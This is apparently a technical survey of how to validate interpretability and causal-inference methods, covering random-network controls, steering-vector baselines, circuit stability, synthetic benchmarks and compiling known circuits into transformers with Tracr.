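In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions that seemed to predict social emotions, because it did not correct for the number of brain locations it tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the lesson to neural networks. A researcher runs the whole analysis on a system known to lack the mechanism being studied, such as a network with random weights, and checks whether the analysis still produces an explanation.

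The paper distinguishes four ways in which an interpretability result can fail:

- **Estimation error.** The result changes with the random seed, the dataset or the settings, or nobody corrected for the number of tests.
- **Misspecification.** Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the network badly.
- **Non-identifiability.** Several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- **A mismatch between the measurement and the claim.** For example, a researcher shows that a probe can read a concept and reports that the network computes it.

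The test based on random networks mainly addresses the last of these. The researcher randomises the weights B times, repeats the analysis each time, and counts the number of random networks, k, that score at least as well as the trained one. The p-value is

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

Huang used the same formula with random sets of heads. With B random controls, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), so reaching p < 0.05 requires at least 20 random networks.

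*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports three experiments with probes, each using 100 randomised networks. In the first, probes classified film reviews as positive or negative from the activations of BERT, a 2018 language model. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the randomised models. When the task was to identify parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did better than those on the randomised models.

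The third experiment used Pythia-160m and tested whether a probe could predict a place's latitude and longitude from its name. Here the randomised networks kept the trained token embeddings, the vectors that represent each token before the first layer. A probe on the embeddings alone reached an R² of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 after the random layers. Probes on the trained model's final layers did significantly better than those on the random layers, which is evidence that training added geographical structure beyond what the embeddings contained.

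Probes succeed on random networks because a random layer scrambles its input without destroying all the information in it. The same could happen with the copying head, H. An attention head with random weights outputs roughly an average of the words in the prompt. "River", "stone" and "lamp" each contribute to that average twice and "cloud" contributes once, so a probe might well identify the fourth word from H's output in an untrained GPT-2. Shuffling the labels would not reveal this, because the output does contain information about the word.

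Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found features that looked interpretable in transformers with random weights. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares the autoencoders themselves with random baselines.

### Why beating a random network is a low bar

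A randomised GPT-2 cannot copy words or do anything else, so if H scores better than its randomised counterpart, this shows only that training gave H some relevant property. Many false claims about H would pass this test, such as the claim that H copies words when it actually suppresses repeated ones.

The test also cannot distinguish between explanations that fit equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the example of a network with one input, X, which is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. A circuit containing only A always gives the right output, and so does one containing only B. Both would easily beat a random network, and there is no reason to prefer either, since the network is the same if A and B swap places.

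Setting the nodes one at a time shows which circuit is correct. If X is 0 and the experimenter sets A to 1, the network outputs 1. The circuit containing only B predicts 0, so it is wrong. Setting only B to 1 rules out the circuit containing only A in the same way, which leaves the circuit with both nodes.

Researchers can also use random networks that keep more of the trained model. They might randomise a single layer to see whether its weights matter, or use a checkpoint from early in training. They can also randomly rotate the activations at one layer and repeat the analysis. The rotation mixes neurons together, so it is a serious test of a claim about an individual neuron, but it is useless for a linear probe, which can learn the rotated version of its original solution and do just as well.

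### Random directions that disturb the model equally

Researchers often conclude that a steering vector represents the intended concept when adding it changes a model's behaviour in the expected way. The usual control is a random vector of the same length, but this comparison may be unfair because a network can be much more sensitive to changes in some directions than in others.

Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *STEERCHECK*, matched vectors by their effect on neutral text instead. They ran the model on prompts unrelated to the behaviour under study and measured the KL divergence, a measure of how far the steered model's next-token probabilities depart from the original ones. They then adjusted the strength of each vector until the divergence was between 0.09 and 0.11. For a small push of strength c along v, the divergence is approximately

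KL ≈ ½ c² vᵀFv

where the matrix F describes how sensitive the model's predictions are to each direction. Matching length leaves vᵀFv free to differ, while matching the divergence allows for it. Because the strength depended only on neutral text, nobody could tune it to improve the behavioural result.

The main experiment concerned a vector meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to agree with a user who is wrong. To build such a vector, one takes pairs of examples, one with the wanted behaviour and one with the unwanted behaviour. The difference between their activations is d_i, and the average of these differences is the steering vector. Luo and colleagues compared it with three families of 320 control directions:

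- isotropic directions, drawn at random from the whole activation space;
- directions drawn at random from the eight dimensions in which the activations vary most (the PCA family);
- sign-randomised directions, built like the real vector after reversing each d_i with probability one half.

Reversing d_i amounts to swapping which example in the pair counts as wanted, so the sign-randomised family is a form of shuffled-label control.

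The real vector changed the behaviour score by 4.232 on average. The table shows how the controls compared. The cosine measures how closely a control's direction matches the real vector's, from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical).

| Control family | 95th percentile of the effect | Controls that matched the real vector | Adjusted p | Controls with a cosine of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 2.349 | 0 of 320 | 0.0094 | 0% |
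| PCA | 3.841 | 0 of 320 | 0.0094 | 7.8% |
| Sign-randomised | 4.115 | 4 of 320 | 0.0156 | 25.3% |

The threshold was 0.01, set in advance, so the vector beat the first two families and failed against the third.

### Why flipping signs leaves the target in place

Sign-randomised directions can still be related to the concept, even though the flips cancel out on average. Suppose every pair has exactly the same difference, d. Flipping signs at random and averaging then gives a small positive or negative multiple of d. Once the researcher scales it up to match the effect on neutral text, the control is either the real vector or its exact opposite.

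Real differences vary from pair to pair, and the overlap is then only partial. Let u be the direction of the real vector, with length one, and n the number of pairs. The part of a sign-randomised vector that lies along u has a standard deviation of rms(d_i·u)/√n, where rms is the root mean square over pairs. The vector's total length is close to rms(‖d_i‖)/√n. Dividing one by the other cancels √n, so the standard deviation of the cosine is approximately

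A = rms(d_i·u) / rms(‖d_i‖)

Adding more pairs therefore does not make the controls less similar to the real vector. For the Qwen vector, A was 0.606 and the measured standard deviation was 0.577. The four control directions that beat the real vector had cosines of 0.80 to 0.93 with it.

Luo and colleagues let the negative result stand despite the similarity between the controls and the target. The p-value is valid if, in the absence of the intended concept, either member of each pair could equally well have been the positive example, and the similarity does not affect that condition. It does change how the failure should be interpreted, because a vector that fails to outperform near-copies of itself may still be connected with the concept. Luo and colleagues recommend reporting A and the distribution of cosines alongside the p-value, which takes no additional runs of the model.

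The success against isotropic directions is also weaker than it looks. In an activation space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost always nearly perpendicular to the vector being tested, yet these directions still produced 26.5% of the vector's effect on average. Across all three families, directions whose cosine with the vector was about 0.3 produced 73% of its effect. The vector does better than a random direction, but many different directions produce most of its effect, which weakens the claim that this one direction represents the concept.

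Changing the prompts revealed a confound that none of the three families could. Luo and colleagues took 64 facts and wrote two prompts for each, one in which the user was wrong and one in which the user was right. They steered Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, each with its own vector, and scored each model's answers in two ways, which gave four cases. Steering improved the score in all four cases when the user was wrong, but lowered it in three of them when the user was right. This suggests that the vector made the model more likely to contradict the user even when the user was right. If they had tested only the prompts in which the user was wrong, steering would have appeared to work in all four cases.

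### Checking that the test can detect an effect

Failing a test is informative only if a real effect would have passed it. The full SteerCheck test is demanding. Both the average effect and the seventh-smallest of the 128 individual effects had to beat the controls, so that a few strong responses were not enough to pass. The anti-sycophancy vector failed the second requirement against all three families of controls.

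Luo and colleagues therefore ran positive controls, cases where they expected an effect. One vector, which makes a model continue English text in French, passed the full test in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. A vector for reducing toxic language, which they expected to do less well, passed in DeepSeek but not in Qwen. These tests used 512 items, 999 controls per family and a more balanced way of flipping signs than the original test, so they show that a test of this design can be passed but not how sensitive the original was. All three passes also become doubtful if the assumption about swapping the examples in a pair is even slightly wrong.

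To measure sensitivity, they implanted effects of known size. The gradient of the behaviour score gives the direction ĝ in which a small push raises the score fastest. Mixing it with a perpendicular direction n̂ gives a vector with any desired alignment t:

v(t) = t ĝ + √(1 − t²) n̂

They built four such vectors at each of seven levels of t and counted a level as detected if at least three of the four exceeded the 95th percentile of all three control families. Here are five of the levels.

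| Alignment t | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean effect | 1.702 | 2.499 | 3.423 | 3.938 | 4.271 |
| Detected | No | No | No | No | Yes |

The real vector's alignment with the gradient was 0.154, so this rule could easily miss a vector as well aligned as the one under study. The sign-randomised family is probably the reason, since its 95th percentile in the main experiment was 4.115. Even a much stricter rule, which requires the vector to beat every control, would detect alignments somewhere between 0.05 and 0.07 if only the isotropic family were used. So the choice of controls can affect a test's sensitivity more than the significance threshold does.

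The implants calibrate only the test of the average. Nobody knows how large an effect the test of the seventh-smallest value can detect, so Luo and colleagues treat that test's failure as a failure to establish the claim, not as evidence against it.

### Correcting for the number of tests

Suppose a researcher tests each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads for copying at p < 0.05, and none of them copies. About seven heads will pass by chance, since 144 × 0.05 = 7.2. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/144 ≈ 0.00035. If each p-value comes from comparing a head with B random controls, it can't be smaller than 1/(B + 1), so the researcher needs at least 2,879 controls per head for any head to pass the corrected threshold.

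Luo and colleagues ran into this limit in their first run, which used 100 directions per family. After correction for three families, the smallest possible p-value was 3/101, or about 0.03, so no vector could have met their threshold of 0.01. With 320 directions per family, the minimum fell to 3/321, or about 0.0093.

Held-out prompts can reduce the number of tests. Huang searched all 144 heads on the first half of the prompts, then tested a single average on the second half, so 1,000 random sets were plenty. This works only if the researcher does not choose different heads after seeing the results on the second half.

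### Comparing a circuit with other circuits

A circuit needs controls of its own, because deleting any large part of a network does damage and keeping any large part preserves some of its behaviour. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, from 2024, has three strict tests:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model do about equally well on the task.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is gone, the performance of what remains is statistically unrelated to the full model's performance.
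- **Minimality:** every edge matters more than an edge on a path added to the circuit at random.

Two circuits compiled from programs into a network's weights passed all three tests. Four circuits that researchers had found by hand passed fewer. An induction circuit in a small transformer passed the independence and minimality tests, and a circuit for completing Python documentation passed only minimality. The two circuits in GPT-2 small passed none. One was the IOI circuit, and the other was for "Greater-Than", the task of naming a later year than the one in the prompt. About half of the Greater-Than circuit's edges could be removed without reducing its faithfulness.

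The paper also compares circuits with random ones, an easier test to pass. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, so they are not arbitrary subnetworks. Under one method of ablation, removing either circuit did more damage than removing the whole model. This did not happen with zero ablation, and the paper concludes that knockout damage alone is not enough to judge a circuit.

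Comparing a circuit with random circuits doesn't show whether it is specific to one task or shared by all of them. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied six tasks, including addition, IOI and science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. They scored every attention head and MLP block on each of 1,000 prompts, and defined a task's circuit as the components that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of the prompts.

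Li and Subramani first compared each circuit with a random set containing the same numbers of heads and MLP blocks. On five of the six tasks, ablating the circuit clearly did more damage than ablating the random set. Many studies would run no further control, but Li and Subramani also ablated the circuits for the other tasks, and the damage was nearly the same. A task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than the other circuits did on average. With a second method of finding circuits, the gap was 5.4 points.

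The circuits were similar because they shared many components. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six had 17 components in common, 14 of them MLP blocks. This overlap undermines a label such as "the addition circuit", but the search may still have worked, since a model may really use the same components for many tasks.

Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific, with gaps of 29.4 and 26.8 points under the two methods. They were also much less consistent. With the first method, only 3.9% of a typical prompt's top neurons were in the task's circuit, compared with 88.6% for heads and MLP blocks. How specific or consistent a circuit seems therefore depends heavily on how finely the researcher divides the network.

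### Repeating the search

Huang ran each experiment twice and got result files that were identical except for the timestamp. This shows the code is reproducible. To test whether the conclusion is stable, a researcher has to change something that should not affect it, such as the sample of prompts.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, did this for three tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They drew 100 new datasets from the original prompts by sampling with replacement (bootstrapping) and searched for a circuit in each. They measured the overlap between two circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of edges in both divided by the number in either. The average was 0.561, which means that two circuits of the same size would share about 72% of their edges.

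Part of the instability comes from the network itself. Méloux and colleagues calculated the exact effect of patching each edge in GPT-2 small and found that its standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. Circuit searches usually rely on a faster gradient-based approximation, for which the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Small changes in the averages can then push edges across the threshold for inclusion in the circuit.

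Circuits were more stable across newly generated prompts (average index 0.790) and across paraphrases (0.799). The paraphrases covered only two of the three tasks, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if the index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples, a standard the average circuit in their study would not meet.

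Changing the analysis settings can matter more than changing the prompts. For Greater-Than in the instruction-tuned Llama model, using the median score instead of the sum, along with a different replacement value, left a circuit overlap of 0.086. Li and Subramani found that the circuits their two methods gave for the same task overlapped by 0.23 on average, while the first method's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56.

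Someone who reports that H belongs to a copying circuit could therefore give the percentage of bootstrap samples, and of reasonable settings, in which H appears. Even a high percentage would not show that H copies. The heads and MLP blocks that Li and Subramani found were highly consistent from prompt to prompt, but ablating them damaged other tasks about as much as the task they were found on.

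## What synthetic ground truth can and cannot show

To measure how often an analysis picks the right head, researchers need cases where the right head is known. Negative controls cannot provide these, because nobody knows which of GPT-2's heads copy, so researchers usually build such cases themselves.

Statisticians who study cause and effect have long worked this way, because of what they call the fundamental problem of causal inference. A person either gets a vaccine or does not, so nobody can observe that person's outcome under both conditions. The average treatment effect is

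ATE = E[Y(1) − Y(0)]

where Y(1) is a person's outcome with the treatment and Y(0) is the same person's outcome without it. One of the two is missing for everybody, so a statistician who estimates the ATE from ordinary records has nothing to check the estimate against.

Networks are easier to study in that a researcher can run the same prompt with head H intact and with H zeroed, and observe both outcomes. But nobody can observe H's role directly, so claims about roles need to be tested on planted cases.

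### Four sources of a known effect

*Evaluation Methods and Measures for Causal Learning Algorithms* (Cheng, Guo and colleagues, 2022) surveys ways to obtain data with a known effect, most of which fit into four groups. Covariates are background features such as age or income.

| Source | What is real | What the researcher supplies | What may be unrealistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully simulated data | Nothing | Covariates, treatment and outcomes | Everything |
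| Real covariates, simulated outcomes | Covariates | The rules for who gets treated and what happens to them | The effect and the confounding |
| Effects injected into real data | The observed data, which a trained model imitates | The size of the effect, and sometimes hidden confounding | Whatever the model imitates badly, and the outcomes nobody observed |
| Comparison with a randomised trial | Covariates and outcomes | A non-random comparison group, or a biased selection from the trial | The confounding, and the kinds of treatment that people run trials on |

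Full simulation gives researchers the most control, since they can vary one feature at a time, but also the most freedom to choose data that suit a favoured method. Using real covariates reduces that freedom only slightly. For example, one popular benchmark combines real data on infants with simulated outcomes. When Curth and colleagues changed its outcome rule to make the treatment effect linear, the ranking of the methods shifted significantly, even though the covariates stayed the same.

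### Training a model to imitate the data

In *RealCause*, Neal, Huang and Raghupathi (2020) tried to make the treatment and outcome rules realistic too. They trained neural networks to predict how likely a person with given covariates is to be treated, and what outcomes follow with and without treatment. RealCause then draws covariates from the real data, and a treatment and an outcome from the networks. Because the networks can also generate the outcome under the other treatment, the researcher knows the true effect in the generated data.

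Neal and colleagues used statistical tests to compare the generated data with the real data. Most of the tests found no difference, but this is weak evidence that the data match when there are many covariates. On one dataset with 177 covariates, a deliberately crude linear model passed all five tests that included the covariates. Three of the five tests that used only treatment and outcome rejected it, with p-values of 0.0002 or less.

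They then scored more than 1,500 estimators on generated versions of three real datasets. Within a given type of outcome model, the settings that predicted outcomes better usually estimated the causal effect at least as well, with median probabilities of 82% to 96%. Predictive accuracy was much less reliable for choosing between types of model.

Poinsot, Panayiotou and colleagues (2025) later found RealCause unstable in *Causal Machine Learning Requires Rigorous Synthetic Experiments for Broader Adoption*. They reproduced a published result in which the effect in the generated data was within 0.17 of the original dataset's true effect of 4.02. Across 100 versions of the original dataset, however, the average error was 0.95 and the largest was 9.45. The ranking of methods also changed from version to version. Researchers know the effect in the generated data exactly, so they can still score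 methods fairly against it. But generated data can look right and still contain quite a different effect from the original data, so the method that scores best may not be the best one for the original data.

Credence, by Parikh, Varjao and colleagues (2022), in *Validating Causal Inference Methods*, lets the user choose the effect. The user specifies a treatment effect f and an amount of hidden confounding g, either of which can be zero or depend on the covariates. Training then minimises, roughly,

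distance from the real data + α × (distance of the effect from f) + β × (distance of the confounding from g)

where α and β set how strictly the model must follow the user's choices.

Parikh and colleagues first tested Credence on simulated data, where they could compute the correct ranking of methods. Credence, trained on a single sample, reproduced that ranking when f and g broadly matched the truth. They then used two real studies that each had a randomised and a non-randomised part. One was of a US employment programme, which raised yearly income by an estimated $886 in the randomised part. For this study, Credence's ranking largely agreed with the trial-based ranking, except on how variable the estimates were.

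The other study concerned class sizes in Tennessee schools. In Credence's tests with g set to zero, most methods had negligible bias, yet the estimates from the non-randomised schools differed significantly from those of the randomised trial. Parikh and colleagues suggest that the trial's results may not generalise to other schools. Hidden confounding in the non-randomised schools could produce the same discrepancy, and setting g to zero assumes there is none. Parikh and colleagues acknowledge that Credence's diagnostics are only as good as the user's assumptions.

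### Removing people from a randomised trial

Another approach keeps the real outcomes and adds only the confounding. *How and Why to Use Experimental Data to Evaluate Methods* (Gentzel, Pruthi and Jensen, 2021) describes how to turn a randomised trial into biased data. The researcher randomly draws a treatment for each participant, with a probability that depends on some covariate, and keeps only the participants who received the treatment drawn for them.

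Suppose a trial has 400 older and 600 younger participants, and half of each group got the drug. The researcher draws "drug" with probability 0.8 for older people and 0.2 for younger ones. On average, this happens:

| | Got the drug, kept | Got no drug, kept | Total kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 160 of 200 | 40 of 200 | 200 of 400 |
| Younger | 60 of 300 | 240 of 300 | 300 of 600 |

Age now affects who has the drug, so it confounds the comparison if it also affects the outcome. But half of each age group remains, so the mix of ages is unchanged, and the effect measured in the full trial is still the right answer. The researcher can check whether a method recovers that answer from the biased half.

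The same method works on GPT-2. A researcher could run every prompt with H set to each of two states, then keep one run per prompt, choosing the active state more often when the fourth word is frequent. The full set of runs gives the true effect of setting H, so the researcher can test whether adjusting for word frequency recovers that effect from the kept runs.

Gentzel and colleagues compared seven methods on 37 datasets from four kinds of source: randomised trials, simulators, real covariates with simulated outcomes, and computer systems such as databases, where they could run the same query under both conditions. The methods performed about as well as one another on the trials, simulators and computer systems, but differed much more on the data with simulated outcomes. Someone who tested only on that data would conclude that the choice of method matters much more than tests on any of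 the other sources indicate.

One possible reason is that the simulated outcome rules are more complicated than real ones. Another is that the confounding in the trial data was too simple, since it depended on a single covariate. Gentzel and colleagues repeated the comparison with two covariates and found that the methods still did about equally well, although they concede that many more covariates might change this. They also note that the confounding may be weak in some datasets. Almost any method would do well on those datasets, so a tie would be little evidence about which method is better.

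Gentzel and colleagues rated the data with real covariates as more realistic than the simulators, yet results from the simulators matched the trials more closely. Including some real data in a test does not necessarily bring its results closer to those on entirely real data.

### Detection curves

A single planted effect shows only whether an analysis can find an effect of that size. To measure how the chance of detection depends on size, the researcher plants effects of increasing size, including zero, and plots how often the analysis reports an effect at each size. This plot is called a detection curve, and the rate at zero is the false-alarm rate. Researchers often summarise the curve by the smallest effect that the analysis detects 80% of the time with a false-alarm rate of 5%.

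Suppose a researcher plants an attention head in small networks and varies how strongly it copies, building 200 networks at each of six strengths. Strength is how much the head raises the log-probability of the right word. At strength zero, the head attends to the right word but does not copy it. The analysis reports copying if a score exceeds a threshold, which the researcher has set using separate networks of strength zero.

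| Planted effect (nats) | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying reported, out of 200 | 10 | 24 | 70 | 128 | 166 | 196 |
| Rate | 5% | 12% | 35% | 64% | 83% | 98% |

The smallest tested effect with a rate of at least 80% is 0.20 nats, and linear interpolation between the neighbouring points gives an 80% crossing at about 0.19 nats. With 200 networks per strength, the 95% interval runs from about 77% to 88% for the 83% rate and from about 3% to 9% for the 5% rate. More networks would narrow both intervals. Luo and colleagues ran a small version of this test with implanted steering vectors.

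The curve helps most with negative results. If the analysis finds no copying in a head of GPT-2, and GPT-2 resembles the planted networks, an effect of 0.30 nats is unlikely, but an effect of 0.10 nats remains quite possible because the analysis would miss an effect that small about two times in three.

The reliability of a positive result also depends on how common copying is. Suppose 5 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads copy with a strength of 0.20 nats and the other 139 do not copy. The analysis would find about 4 of the 5 and wrongly report about 7 of the others, so only about 37% of the heads it reported would be copying heads.

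A detection curve also needs realistic data at zero effect. RealCause has a setting for effect size, but it multiplies both of a person's possible outcomes by the same number. This scales the noise along with the effect, so a larger setting doesn't make the effect easier to detect, and a setting of zero makes every outcome zero. Credence suits detection curves better because the user can set the effect, f, to zero without changing how much the outcomes vary.

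### What passing and failing support

Suppose an analysis does well on the planted networks and then identifies H as a copying head in GPT-2. The conclusion that it is probably right about H depends on four premises:

1. The planted answer is true. The network copies by means of the planted head, and not by another route that appeared during training.
2. The case is fair. It meets the assumptions the analysis needs, and the evidence could single out the planted answer.
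3. The analysis found the planted head often and raised few false alarms.
4. GPT-2 resembles the planted networks in every respect that affects whether the analysis works.

A failure counts against the analysis even without the fourth premise. If a method fails on a case that is true and fair, it can fail even when its assumptions hold. It might still work on GPT-2, but anyone who uses it there has to explain how GPT-2 differs from the case where it failed.

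A test can easily be unfair. Conmy and colleagues, for example, used circuits defined by zeroing to score algorithms that relied on resampling. Poinsot and colleagues deliberately ran an unfair test on CausalNF, a method that estimates counterfactuals. They trained it on data from two causal models that produce identical observations but different counterfactuals. No method could use the observations to tell the two models apart, so an error on one of them does not count against CausalNF. But the test showed that CausalNF converged on the same model every time, so its errors always went in the same direction.

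Success does require the fourth premise, which researchers can never fully check. They can compare planted networks with GPT-2 on features they have thought of, as later work does for transformers trained to carry out a chosen circuit, but the networks may differ in an important way that nobody has considered.

### Simulated graphs that sorting could solve

A well-documented case of this comes from research on causal discovery, which tries to infer a causal graph from data. The usual benchmark draws a random graph and gives each arrow a random weight. Each variable is then a weighted sum of its causes plus noise. From 2018, algorithms such as NOTEARS and GOLEM recovered these graphs very well.

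Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, showed that the simulated data contain a clue. If A causes B with weight w, and B has no other causes, then

Var(B) = w² Var(A) + Var(noise of B)

B therefore varies more than A whenever w is above 1 or below −1. Typical benchmarks draw weights evenly from 0.5 to 2 and from −2 to −0.5, so two thirds of arrows meet this condition. The noise often makes B vary more on the other arrows too. In a chain of three variables with weights of 1.5 and noise of variance 1, the variances are 1, 3.25 and 8.31, so sorting by variance gives the causal order.

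Reisach and colleagues used "varsortability" to measure how well sorting variables by variance recovers their causal order. It is the fraction of directed paths that lead from a variable with lower variance to one with higher variance. It averaged above 0.94 in their simulations, where 0.5 is chance. A simple baseline that sorts the variables by variance, then uses regression to decide which earlier variables affect each later one, matched NOTEARS and GOLEM. When they rescaled every variable to the same variance, NOTEARS and the version of GOLEM that assumes equal noise did far worse. In a real protein dataset, varsortability was only 0.57.

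Rescaling does not make the benchmark safe, because it leaves correlations unchanged. In the three-variable chain, the correlation is 0.83 between the first two variables and 0.94 between the last two. Reisach and colleagues found that they could beat chance by guessing that a chain runs in the direction of rising correlations. *A Scale-Invariant Sorting Criterion to Find a Causal Order* (2023) describes a related pattern in how much of each variable's variance the other variables explain. An algorithm that sorts by this measure recovers the causal structure equally well from raw and rescaled data.

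Others dispute that variance explains the algorithms' success. *Structure Learning with Continuous Optimization* (2023) argues that variance may not dominate how NOTEARS and GOLEM search, at least in the settings the paper examines. *Sortability of Time Series Data* (2024) summarises the objection that the algorithms sometimes do badly even when varsortability is high, and that rescaling may hurt them because they assume every variable has the same noise variance. In the chain, rescaling changes the three noise variances from 1 each to 1, 0.31 and 0.12.

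This explanation may not cover all the results. The algorithms still did well on raw data when Reisach and colleagues simulated unequal noise, with standard deviations between 0.5 and 2. But rescaling may break the assumption in a more harmful way, because it makes the noise shrink steadily along the causal order.

The dispute is about why the algorithms did well. Either way, a method that only sorts and regresses can get an excellent score on the benchmark, so such a score is weak evidence that a method would work on data without the clue. Planted circuits could have the same problem. If the planted heads also had unusually large outputs, an analysis could find them by size alone. Ranking the heads by output size and scoring that ranking like any other method would reveal this.

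### The case for more synthetic experiments

Poinsot and colleagues accept these criticisms but argue for better synthetic experiments rather than fewer. Real datasets with known effects are scarce, and none contains true counterfactuals. Only a simulation lets researchers change one feature, such as the amount of hidden confounding, and leave everything else alone. They also want researchers to test models such as RealCause on fully synthetic data before relying on them, because these models are causal methods too and make their own errors.

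Their main demand is that researchers describe how they chose the test cases. A report should state which causal models, questions and datasets the test covers, how the researchers generated them, and how often each kind of case appears. These frequencies matter because they affect the average score. A method that succeeds on 90% of simple graphs and 30% of complicated ones scores 84% if nine tenths of the graphs are simple, and 60% if half are.

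They also recommend starting with an easy case and adding one complication at a time, including some that violate the method's assumptions. CausalNF, for example, assumes that each causal mechanism is smooth and reversible. When they broke this assumption in one experiment by distorting the noise, CausalNF's errors did not increase significantly. They caution that the simulation may have been an easy one, so the result does not show that the assumption is unimportant.

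Poinsot and colleagues agree that synthetic tests are not sufficient, because a simulation contains only features that somebody thought to include. They regard synthetic tests and real experiments as complementary. The varsortability case supports both points. The benchmark was misleading because its designers had not noticed a regularity in it, but Reisach and colleagues could measure that regularity because they knew the true graphs.

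### Right predictions from wrong graphs

Even a good planted case can mislead if researchers score the wrong thing. *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated laboratory in which language models act as scientists. A hidden causal graph and a set of equations determine how the properties of imaginary crystals, including a "resonance frequency", depend on one another. The model is given records of earlier crystals and can experiment on one crystal by shifting its properties. It then predicts the frequency of another crystal that follows the same equations, and gives the causal graph it has inferred. Every task has a new random graph, so the model cannot rely on remembered facts.

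Yang and colleagues scored the prediction and the graph separately. The graph score, F1, is 1 if the model lists exactly the right arrows, and missing or false arrows lower it. On graphs with six variables, the two scores ranked the ways of gathering evidence differently for GPT-5.2-high:

| Evidence | Correct predictions | F1 for the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Records only | 92% | 0.47 |
| Records and the model's own experiments | 80% | 0.80 |

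Part of this gap is expected. A model can predict the frequency using only an equation that links the frequency to the other properties. The graph score also counts the arrows among those other properties, which the prediction does not require. A model can therefore have a low F1 even if it correctly represents what determines the frequency.

When Yang and colleagues replaced the linear equations with quadratic ones on the same four-variable graphs, GPT-5-mini's correct predictions fell from 48% to 24%, but its graph score held up. It could still find plausible causes but got the equation wrong. Giving GPT-5-mini a prepared series of informative experiments, instead of letting it choose its own, raised its correct predictions on four-variable graphs from 48% to 90% but lowered its graph score.

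Many runs failed because the model stopped too soon. Models used only about half of their permitted experiments, whether they succeeded or failed. Failed runs tended to end with a hypothesis that contradicted data the model had already collected. Making GPT-5-mini check its hypothesis against those data before answering raised its correct predictions from 48% to 60%. Newer models may score higher, and Yang and colleagues limit their claims to synthetic systems with three to seven variables.

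In a network with a planted circuit, researchers can score a proposed circuit's heads and connections as well as its output.

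## Building networks that contain a known circuit

A researcher can plant a mechanism in a network by writing the weights directly, training the network to imitate an algorithm, or fine-tuning a behaviour into an existing language model. These methods differ in how much the researcher then knows about the network's true mechanism.

| Method | What the researcher knows | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
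| Compile a program into weights | What every component does | Whether an analysis would do as well on weights that came from training |
| Train a network to match an algorithm | Which components the training assigned to each step | Whether other components help, and how closely the network resembles a natural one |
| Fine-tune a behaviour into a language model | What behaviour the training added | Which components produce it |

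### Writing a transformer as a program

RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language) is a small programming language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021) introduced it, partly to work out how many layers and heads a transformer needs for a task. A RASP variable holds one value for each token position. An elementwise operation changes the value at each position separately, as an MLP does. Two other operations together move information between positions, as an attention head does. "Select" determines which positions each position reads from, and "aggregate" averages the values there.

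*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. Its main example computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". The same program is implemented by the tiny transformer whose circuit depended on whether researchers zeroed or resampled activations.

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
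```

The first line marks each "x" with a 1 and every other token with a 0. The second selects, for each position, that position and all earlier ones. The third averages the marks over the selected positions. On the input "xacx" this gives:

| Token | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is_x | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Tokens it reads from | x | x, a | x, a, c | x, a, c, x |
| frac_prevs | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

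Tracr compiles a program in six steps:

1. It draws a graph with a node for each operation.
2. It lists the values that each variable could take, which is possible because the vocabulary and the input length are limited.
3. It turns each elementwise operation into an MLP and each select-aggregate pair into an attention head.
4. It assigns these blocks to layers, so that each block comes after the ones it depends on.
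5. It gives every variable its own dimensions of the residual stream and stacks the blocks into a model.
6. It fills in the weight matrices.

The compiled network for this program has a 14-dimensional residual stream. Twelve dimensions hold the input, including each token's identity and position, and the other two hold is_x and frac_prevs. The first MLP writes is_x, and an attention head in the next layer reads it and writes frac_prevs. Tracr's transformers alternate between attention and MLPs, starting with attention, so the network also has an attention layer before these two layers and an MLP after them, neither of which does anything.

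Tracr makes the head average correctly by multiplying its attention scores by a large number, 100 by default. The head then divides its attention almost equally among the selected positions and gives almost none to the rest. At "c" it gives a third of its attention to each of "x", "a" and "c", and outputs 1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 0 = 1/3. A RASP program can also select no positions, but a real head's attention must add up to one. Tracr therefore puts a special token at the start of every input, and the head attends to that token when no other position is selected.

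A researcher could plant the copying head, H, with a similar program:

```
prev_word = aggregate(select(indices, indices - 1, ==), tokens)
match = select(prev_word, tokens, ==)
next_word = aggregate(match, tokens)
```

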